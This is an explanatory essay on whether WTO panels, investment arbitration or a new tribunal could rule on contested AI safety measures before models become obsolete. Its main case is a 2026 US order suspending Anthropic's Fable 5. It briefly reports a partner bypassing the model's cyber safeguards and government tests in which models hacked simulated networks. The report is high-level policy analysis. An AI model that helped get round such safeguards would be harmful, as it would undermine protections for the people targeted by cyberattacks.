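# Whether trade dispute settlement could adjudicate contested AI safety measures fast enough

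## AI restrictions and the bodies that could hear a challenge

In trade dispute settlement, a government, or sometimes a foreign company, asks a neutral tribunal to decide whether a state's restriction on foreign goods, services or investment breaks a treaty. The best-known forum is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members and whose agreements set the rules for most world trade. Companies bring claims through a separate system, arbitration under investment treaties, and both systems are older than the commercial AI industry.

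Governments now impose AI safety measures, which are restrictions on the release, sale, export or use of an AI system that they justify on safety or security grounds. When such a measure hurts a foreign supplier, that supplier's government may argue that the danger is exaggerated or that the real aim is to protect domestic firms. A tribunal could in principle decide who is right, but it would have to rule while the restricted model was still worth having, and developers replace their models within months.

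### What governments restrict

The measures fall into five kinds, and a single act can be of more than one kind.

In pre-release vetting, a government examines a model before the public can use it. An American executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, June 2, 2026). The scheme is voluntary on paper. Section 3(c) denies that the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). The White House finalized its testing framework in August without releasing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called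 the result a de facto licensing system. The secrecy would hamper a complainant, who has to show a tribunal what a measure is before arguing that it is unlawful.

A withdrawal order removes a model that is already on the market. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from the American company Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, called the episode chaotic.

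A ban on a foreign model targets the model's origin. On October 19, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order telling federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their systems. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reported that the order also blocks new purchases and covers third-party products built with DeepSeek. The department's stated concerns include the location of the company's servers in China and the possibility of Chinese authorities accessing sensitive American data. Private users in the United States can still download the company's models, mostly for free. Bans and withdrawal orders are both deployment restrictions because they keep a particular model or service from users, wholly or in part.

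Export controls, by contrast, keep a country's own technology from foreigners. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they plan to restrict or ban. Exporters could face limits on models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already exceed that size. China's commerce ministry cited national security and "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control". The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted, it leaves out access through application programming interfaces, which let a customer's software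 call a model that stays on the developer's servers. This is a large gap, because a foreign customer could go on using a large Chinese model without being able to run a copy.

Conformity rules leave the market open to any provider whose systems comply. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, which requires providers to show that systems it classes as high-risk meet its requirements. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists the requirements in the draft Act: risk assessment, high-quality data, logging, detailed documentation, human oversight, and a high level of robustness, security and accuracy.

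### Why a safety rule becomes a trade complaint

A safety rule determines who may sell and on what terms, so it can shut out foreign suppliers whatever its purpose. Some rules do so openly, as the American order does by naming DeepSeek. China's commerce ministry called that order discriminatory, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and demanded that it revoke the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

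Other measures exclude suppliers through criteria. A draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would have regulators identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" on the basis of "non-technical risks" and then restrict "high-risk suppliers". At a WTO meeting on June 4, 2026, China argued that this would let regulators exclude whole countries' companies on the pretext of security. This account comes from *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the state-run Global Times and gives only the Chinese side.

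A rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden foreign suppliers more, because they may have to repeat tests they have already passed at home. Export controls instead harm foreign buyers. The European Parliament's (2026) resolution on AI and trade, adopted on May 20, invokes WTO rules for export controls too, particularly those on non-discrimination and on transparency about export restrictions.

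Trade law also appeals to a government with a grievance because WTO rules, as Azevedo points out, are binding and come with an enforcement procedure, whereas most international texts on AI are voluntary principles. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) fits conformity rules best. It covers mandatory product requirements, voluntary standards, and the related testing and certification. It lets governments pursue aims such as national security and human safety, as long as their rules do not discriminate unjustifiably or obstruct trade unnecessarily.

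How far that agreement applies to AI is unsettled. Benifei (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that AI enters trade inside goods, as digitally delivered services and through data flows. A robot containing a language model is a good, but the same model on a website looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement opens markets only in the sectors each member has listed. 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI also fits the TBT Agreement poorly, because its drafters had in mind tangible goods with fixed properties, while an AI system can keep changing.

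### Who can complain, and to whom

Only governments can bring complaints at the WTO, so a company must first persuade its own government to take up the case. A panel, normally three people appointed for that dispute, decides whether the measure breaks the WTO agreements, following the procedure in a treaty called the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU). If the complaining government wins, the panel rules that the other government must bring its measure into line. If that government fails to comply, the winner can get permission to suspend trade concessions of equivalent value, but it receives no damages for past losses. A panel's report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a meeting of all WTO members, adopts it. The losing government can currently block adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

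China would have difficulty challenging the DeepSeek order at the WTO because the order governs what federal agencies may use and buy, and the main WTO agreements largely exempt government purchasing. A separate procurement agreement binds only the members that have joined it, and China has spent years negotiating to join. China has also used the exemption to defend its own regulations. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of how WTO members object to each other's digital rules, describes a case in which China said amendments had limited some proposed regulations to government procurement, which took them outside the TBT Agreement.

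Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor bring a claim directly against a government if a treaty between the investor's home state and the host state allows it. Usually each side names one arbitrator and a third presides. The arbitrators apply the treaty's promises, such as fair and equitable treatment and compensation for expropriation. A winning investor gets money, which courts in most countries will help it collect, but rarely gets the measure removed. The claimant also needs an investment in the host country, such as a subsidiary or a data center, and a developer that serves users over the internet from abroad may have none. DeepSeek could not bring a claim against the United States even if it had an investment there, because the United States and China have no investment treaty in force with each other.

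A full arbitral tribunal can take months to assemble, so several arbitration institutes let a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, whom the institute appoints within about a day. This arbitrator decides only on interim relief, a temporary order that protects a party's position until the tribunal decides the case. The tribunal can later change or lift the order. A claimant can use this option only if the treaty or contract allows arbitration under such an institute's rules. The World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, which handles many investment treaty claims, has no emergency arbitrators, and the DSU offers governments nothing similar.

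A company can bring its own challenge in domestic court. Judges decide under national law whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and respected constitutional rights. They can annul the measure and, in urgent cases, suspend it within days. However, a company can seldom base its claim on WTO law, because courts in the United States and the European Union generally refuse to enforce that law at a private party's request.

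### AI rules in the WTO's committees

Governments have so far taken their objections to AI rules to WTO committees, which do not issue rulings. The TBT Agreement requires members to notify one another of draft regulations that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade. If comments on the draft do not settle the matter, a member can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee. That member states its objection, others may support it, and the regulating member replies. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks 2023), a presentation by a WTO Secretariat lawyer, describes these concerns as the committee's means of managing trade tensions.

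The EU notified the AI Act under this process in November 2021, while it was still a proposal, and China raised a concern in March 2022. According to Azevedo, China asked the EU to narrow its definition of "AI systems" and to drop a provision giving market surveillance authorities access to a system's source code. The EU answered that a technology-neutral definition would outlast changes in the technology, and that it had drawn on the OECD's definition. It said authorities would have to give reasons for requesting source code and would need the code to check a high-risk system. From November 2022 through 2023, China turned to the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU replied that the penalties were modeled on those in its existing laws, such as its data protection regulation.

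Lachmann doubts that the exchange changed much. China initially raised eight points and later dropped some, including the one about the definition, even though the definition in the final Act stayed broad. The EU explained the law in its replies but did not incorporate others' suggestions. It did at least address the substance, whereas in earlier disputes over digital rules some governments had denied that the committee could discuss the matter at all. India once argued that its measures fell outside the TBT Agreement because their objective was national security, and the United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among legitimate objectives.

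Up to the summer of 2025, Lachmann counted 47 such concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee, 25 of them raised since 2020. China had to respond to 19 and the EU to 16, and China had raised 14 of the 16 against the EU. Since 2017, members have raised their concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, with little sign that China is willing to adapt either law. China did, however, abandon another contested cybersecurity measure. The trade at stake averages $159 billion in imports per cybersecurity concern, according to a preliminary Secretariat study that Locks cites.

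Some of these arguments have moved to the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, where China attacked the EU's draft Cybersecurity Act in June 2026. According to the Third World Network, members also used the council to question cybersecurity measures by China and Vietnam, American measures on services and Indian measures on mobile apps. In the foreword to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the organization's role as a forum for discussion and cooperation is especially relevant to AI because the technology is so complex and fast-moving.

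No AI safety measure appears to have reached a WTO panel or an investment tribunal by early December 2026. The evidence is firmer for the WTO, which publishes every request for a panel, than for investment arbitration, where the parties can sometimes keep a claim confidential. Lachmann found only a handful of WTO decisions on any aspect of the digital economy, all from before the Appellate Body stopped working. Trade concerns raised in committee do sometimes reach a panel. The TBT Agreement has been involved in 57 disputes, of which 11 led to findings under it, and all 11 had also been the subject of a trade concern. China's concern about the AI Act has not reached a panel. China's commerce ministry did not announce a WTO case over DeepSeek, although its spokesperson promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The nearest precedents are two challenges to restrictions on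 hardware. In December 2022, China requested consultations, the step before a panel, over American export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese company Huawei brought an investment claim over its exclusion from Sweden's 5G networks.

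## How quickly a ruling would have to come

A ruling on an AI safety measure comes fast enough if it can still change what a developer may sell or a customer may use. The time available depends on the complaint. When a government switches off a model by emergency order, the people who relied on it need an answer within days or weeks. When a government keeps out a single model, a ruling is useful for about one model generation, the months before a better model replaces it. A standing rule, such as a licensing scheme or a conformity test, stays in force for years and applies to models not yet built, so even a slow ruling on it can matter.

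The best measure of the emergency timescale is an American order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days.

### The June 2026 export control

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an opponent of the order in court. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both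 models for everyone.

Commerce could act this quickly because its export regulations allow it to send "is informed" letters. Such a letter notifies a single company that it needs a license, and the requirement applies immediately, without the usual public notice and comment (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

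The government did not publicly set out its reasons. The fullest account came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whom Rozenshtein quotes. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

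Anthropic gave a different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic then tested other models and reported on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

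Both sides accepted that a bypass existed, and Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. A tribunal would have had to answer that technical question within about two weeks to make any difference.

The shutdown also affected users outside the United States. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, had developers in Canada who could no longer do their work. The US government restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26, but four days later Anthropic was still working with officials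 on access for its international partners. In a trade complaint, Britain or Canada would have had to treat the order as an export restriction that discriminated by nationality. They could hardly have called it protectionist, since the supplier that lost its customers was American.

### A settlement before any judge could rule

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, eleven days into the shutdown. It asked the judge to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. In its complaint, Legion argued in part that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

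Anthropic did not join the suit and negotiated instead. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's figures, but raises more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center's view of the old safeguards is in tension with the order, because the center is part of the Commerce Department.

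Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers computing power and earlier access to its models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

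Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. A long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale. A company in that position may prefer a deal in three weeks to a favorable ruling in three months, even if it believes the order is unlawful. Its customers had no part in the negotiations, and the settlement did not protect them against a second shutdown.

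### The vetting framework

ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order came ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary vetting. An earlier version of the vetting plan gave the government 90 days with each new model, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The public may wait longer than the 30 days in the signed version, because after that period the developer shares the model with its trusted partners, usually before a general release.

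OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework was complete. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

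No trade tribunal could review a 12-day hold on one model before it ended. A complainant would have to challenge the framework behind the holds, which is a matter of years. Supporters call the framework a modest step. The America First Policy Institute argues that it formalizes the early access that developers already gave trusted defenders and lets the government learn about new capabilities in time to protect critical infrastructure. Conner disagrees, arguing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten any developer that declines to take part. Lutnick's wording supports Conner's reading. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve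 Fable 5".

A voluntary scheme is harder to challenge in court than a compulsory one. Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute, but a developer that has agreed to wait has no order to challenge. Secrecy also makes a challenge harder. In the Lawfare analysis of October 2026, Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign government would need the answer to the last question before it could frame a complaint. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. A columnist at Semafor suspects that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out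 how to evaluate the models.

### How long a model stays current

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, five months to the day after Fable 5. Other gaps were shorter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two months after the company unveiled a preview of Mythos, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June and followed it with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic even released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, while Fable 5 was still offline, as *The Once and Future Fable 5* noted at the time.

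The research organization Epoch AI measures how much new models improve by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at that rate. The lead disappeared sooner than that. On November 17, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

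AI progress is also speeding up, at least at one company. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. At that rate, a legal case of the same length would cover about twice as much progress as it would have a year or two ago.

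For a dispute about safety, the most relevant figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on December 1, reports that both models compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation that the government held back in June, had never compromised that network. If a tribunal had taken up the GPT-5.6 restriction in July and ruled in December that the model was safe enough for open release, the ruling could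 have been correct but would have had almost no bearing on what OpenAI was selling by then.

By these figures, one model generation lasts two to five months. A tribunal would have less time than that if the government acted late in a model's life. However, people go on using older models after new ones are released. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Models that users can download may stay in use even longer. A ruling after five months therefore still has some value to the developer, though much less than an earlier one.

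### Moot, stale and still useful rulings

A case is moot when no decision could still help the complainant. This can happen because a newer model supersedes the banned one, so nobody wants the banned model any more even though the ban remains in force. It can also happen because the government withdraws the measure, as in Legion's case. Governments have done this in export disputes before. In 2007 the State Department told an exporter of defense goods that it would stop denying the company's license applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, then dismissed the company's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment, leaving no ruling in place.

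Even after a quick hearing, a government can claim that a case is moot before the judge rules. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023) concerns export rules on files for 3-D-printed guns. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction on May 5, 2021, and the judge heard them nine days later. Before the judge could rule, the government filed a notice suggesting that the case was moot, and it later argued that the State Department no longer regulated the files.

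American courts make an exception to mootness for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties. Legion might have relied on it, since Commerce had reserved the right to act again, but the company dropped its suit and no judge considered the point. WTO panels have more freedom and have sometimes ruled on measures that had already ended. Mootness is also less likely to defeat a claim for money, because an investor who lost five months of sales can still collect compensation years later.

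A ruling is stale when the measure still matters but the evidence concerns an older system. In the June case, the evidence in Amazon's report would have been outdated within three weeks, because Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a different classifier from the one Amazon's researchers had bypassed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found the returned model more restrictive, with basic biology questions blocked.

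Outdated evidence can make a government too lenient or too strict. A finding that one model's safeguards were adequate may lead a government to admit a more capable successor too easily. A finding that a restriction was justified because only one model had a dangerous ability no longer holds once competitors catch up, which can happen quickly. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks as the June controls ended.

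Legal questions stay relevant longer than technical ones. The June order depended on whether a person abroad who sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply has received an "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code, and because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations. The essay also finds it odd that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, and then applied it to all foreigners. Neither point depends on what Fable 5 could do. A court ruling on them in 2028 would come too late for Legion's Canadian developers, but it would govern the next such letter.

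A trade ruling can have a similar effect if the complainant challenges a rule itself, which WTO law calls an "as such" challenge, rather than one application of it. If a panel finds that the rule breaks a treaty, the government has to change it, which affects every later model. A ruling on a single order formally settles only that order, although later panels usually follow the reasoning of earlier ones. A government that expects a slow case therefore does better to challenge the rule, but the secrecy of the American vetting framework would make that harder.

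## The case for a trade-style tribunal with fixed deadlines

Supporters of a tribunal for AI disputes expect governments to disguise protection of domestic firms as safety measures. Without a neutral judge, a foreign government that suspects this can only accept the restriction or retaliate. A judge who must give reasons can reject the pretexts and leave honest safety measures in place. Supporters attribute the delays in existing tribunals to the way governments designed them, and think governments could design a faster one. No single proposal contains the whole argument, which draws on the work of trade lawyers, people drafting AI treaties and arbitration lawyers.

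### Protection disguised as safety

Trade law gives governments a reason to mislabel job protections as safety measures. According to *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Law, AI will displace many workers and governments will respond with import restrictions, tariffs, subsidies and prohibitions. WTO rules forbid many of these or leave their legality in doubt, but they expressly accept human safety and national security as aims. A government that wants to shield its programmers from a foreign model therefore has a stronger legal case if it calls the model unsafe. The essay proposes that the WTO develop tools for telling legitimate labor protections from disguised protectionism, and a judge of safety claims would need similar ones.

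The label is also hard to check from outside. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act, alleging protectionism* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the EU's draft act would apply a test of "non-technical risks", which China calls a pretext, in 18 sectors. But a supplier's home country can be a real risk if its government can force the company to hand over data, so outsiders cannot tell the motive from the rule's wording. Someone has to examine how the rule works in practice and whether it treats equally risky suppliers alike.

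The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a similar accusation about export controls. It argues that some countries seek strategic advantage "under the guise of" technology control, that these measures have not stopped AI from spreading, and that they make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The organization is based in Beijing, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which would gain from fewer foreign restrictions. The same accusation could be made against China's draft export list of October 2026.

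WTO judges have experience separating a measure's stated purpose from its effect. In a case about clean-energy tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, the United States relied entirely on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals", as *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026) explains. The exception does not cover measures that discriminate unjustifiably or restrict trade in disguise. The panel found that the credits depended on using domestic products, and it ruled against the United States.

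Measures with a genuine safety purpose can survive the same scrutiny. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos against a challenge by Canada. It accepted that the fibers cause cancer and that no milder rule would have given the protection France had chosen. The ruling let France keep its ban and gave it a stronger answer to charges of protectionism. Supporters of a tribunal think a government with a sound AI safety measure could hope for the same result.

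Supporters of a tribunal fear that governments would otherwise retaliate against each other. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, WTO members have agreed not to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, so they can retaliate only after a neutral ruling and only up to a cap. A government that skips these steps could target anything, including safety work, for instance by no longer sharing test results on dangerous capabilities. The World Internet Conference argues that mistrust and restricted information channels have already weakened countries' ability to assess AI risks together.

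### What the proposals contain

The conference's report is the most direct attempt to borrow from the WTO. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the program that produced it. The report draws on international bodies in nuclear safety, climate, trade, health, aviation and shipping, and looks to the WTO for how to design "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms". It says present mechanisms for AI disputes "lack authority and timeliness". It calls for binding mediation and arbitration open to governments, companies, research institutions and the public, which would admit far more complainants than the WTO does.

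The proposal does not specify who would appoint the arbitrators or what law they would apply. It also sets no time limits, even though the same report contrasts international rule-making, which takes years, with AI systems that change by the month or week. The wider framework would center on the United Nations, and the report warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. A year later the same program published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which proposes five joint mechanisms covering model evaluation, verification, incident reporting, the governance of agents and open models, and capacity building. None of them is a tribunal, but the joint evaluations could help one because they are meant to produce evidence that different countries can compare and review.

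*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a broad treaty with separate protocols for urgent problems. The safety protocol would set up a political council, a scientific commission, a regulatory agency, a joint laboratory and an "Adjudicator". The Adjudicator would hear disputes between member states, applying existing international law and any new rules the council adopts. It would send its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties.

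This last step makes the design formally weaker than the WTO's. WTO members adopt a panel report automatically unless a party appeals or every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave enforcement to the council, do not say what happens if it ignores the Adjudicator, and set no time limits for rulings.

They do supply a standard that a judge could apply. Any globally coordinated restriction must be proportionate to the AI system's risk, which they define as the likelihood of harm times its severity. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe from some model at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A restriction that looks excessive at the low estimate may be proportionate at the high one, since the expected harm is a hundred times greater. Where science cannot narrow the range, they want regulators to be guided by the most cautious estimates.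 A complainant who argued only that a danger was exaggerated would then usually lose. It would do better to argue disguised protectionism, by showing that the government had spared a domestic model with the same risk.

Few other designers of AI treaties have paid dispute settlement much attention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Dispute settlement is not among the five supporting processes it examines, which are building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives.

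Some trade lawyers think a new treaty is unnecessary because the TBT Agreement already covers much AI regulation. Marta Soprana argues that the EU's AI Act counts as a technical regulation under that agreement because it is mandatory and sets characteristics for identifiable products. If she is right, an existing tribunal could already hear a complaint about the Act. The agreement also presumes that rules following international standards create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. Azevedo likewise sees the agreement as a useful tool for AI, but mainly through its committee.

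Support for a WTO role in AI is much broader than support for litigation. The World Economic Forum's *An Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2024) describes the WTO as one of the few effective global platforms for governments to discuss generative AI and harmonize their rules. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, prepared a paper for the WTO's 14th ministerial conference that treats AI rules as legitimate in aim but says they may create barriers to trade. For disputes over industrial policy, the paper recommends transparency and committee work where formal cases are not "politically realistic".

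### Deadlines as a cure for delay

Governments wrote the present timetable for WTO disputes, so they can change it. The rules let the defending government block the first request for a panel but not the second. In early 2026, for example, the Dispute Settlement Body agreed to set up a panel on India's incentives for batteries and electric vehicles only after China's second request, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal*. The delay, usually about a month, gives the parties more time to settle, but it would use up a fifth of the time available in a dispute over an AI model with a five-month life. Members could abolish the first refusal for urgent cases without changing how panels reason.

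The DSU has a faster track for urgent cases, including those about perishable goods. Governments must start consultations within 10 days instead of 30, the complainant can request a panel after 20 days instead of 60, and the panel should aim to report within three months instead of six. An AI model that competitors will overtake within months is similar to perishable goods because it loses value quickly. This track could produce a panel report in about five months if panelists are appointed quickly, which is barely within one model generation. However, three months is only a target, and a panel that misses it faces no penalty.

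Other fields have firmer deadlines. A 1996 British statute entitles either party to a construction contract to an adjudicator's decision, normally within 28 days. The decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling. At the Olympic Games, a special division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport aims to decide within 24 hours. Emergency arbitrators in commercial disputes usually have between five days and about two weeks to decide. Construction disputes can be highly technical, but adjudicators can decide them quickly because mistakes can be corrected later. An AI tribunal could likewise issue a quick provisional decision, followed by a full one.

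Among AI proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to fixed deadlines. This draft treaty would ban large training runs and put big clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. A party that raises a concern about compliance would get an acknowledgment within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. The drafters chose a timetable of "hours and days" because, as in trade, governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own only if it comes soon enough. Unilateral action could be much graver here than a tariff, since other parties might disable a persistent violator's chips.

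The draft is a limited precedent for a trade tribunal because an Executive Council, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's, would decide disputes instead of independent arbitrators. Many of its disputes would also be simpler than trade disputes, and short deadlines are easier to keep when the rule is a numerical limit. Inspectors can try to establish whether a training run exceeded the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, whereas a trade judge would have to weigh the danger, the alternatives and the treatment of rival products to decide whether a restriction was justified.

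A deadline could help even if the parties settle before it. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) observe in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* that technology companies and governments resolve most of their disputes by negotiation, often with legal proceedings under way or threatened. A government that must defend its evidence before a judge in 60 days has a reason to check that evidence now. In June 2026 Anthropic had no such deadline to use in negotiations, and Commerce never had to set out its evidence in public.

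### Letting companies complain

A company that depends on its government to sue may wait a long time, because the government has other disputes and exporters to consider. The World Internet Conference would avoid this delay by opening its procedures to companies. Investment treaties already do this in part, and Lightfoot and colleagues count more than 2,500 of them.

Technology companies have brought relatively few such claims so far, and most of those did not concern new regulation. Lightfoot and colleagues predict that the number will rise as governments regulate more, and they list the rollout of AI among the likely sources of conflict. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* uses earlier challenges to security restrictions on technology to consider how arbitrators might treat AI rules. Eftekhar's *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty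 Arbitrations* (2026) takes up the same subject. These predictions are informed, but some come from people with a financial interest in the claims. Two of the Lightfoot study's three authors work at Cooley, which, like White & Case, is a law firm that could earn fees from them.

Requiring a local investment would still leave out many developers. Meta has users in almost every country but offices in only 37, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. They think long-term service contracts and local networks of users might also count as investments, which would help some companies without offices. To give every affected company a hearing, governments would have to create a right to complain that does not depend on investment. They would also have to let the tribunal suspend a restriction, since investment tribunals normally award only money.

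### What would have to be true

The case for a tribunal depends on how common disguised protectionism is. The June 2026 order is a poor example because it hurt an American supplier. Bans on foreign models, such as the DeepSeek order, are better examples. But governments usually defend these bans on security grounds, and trade treaties contain security exceptions. If governments can invoke those exceptions without serious review, they can defend protectionist measures as security measures, and the tribunal will have little to judge.

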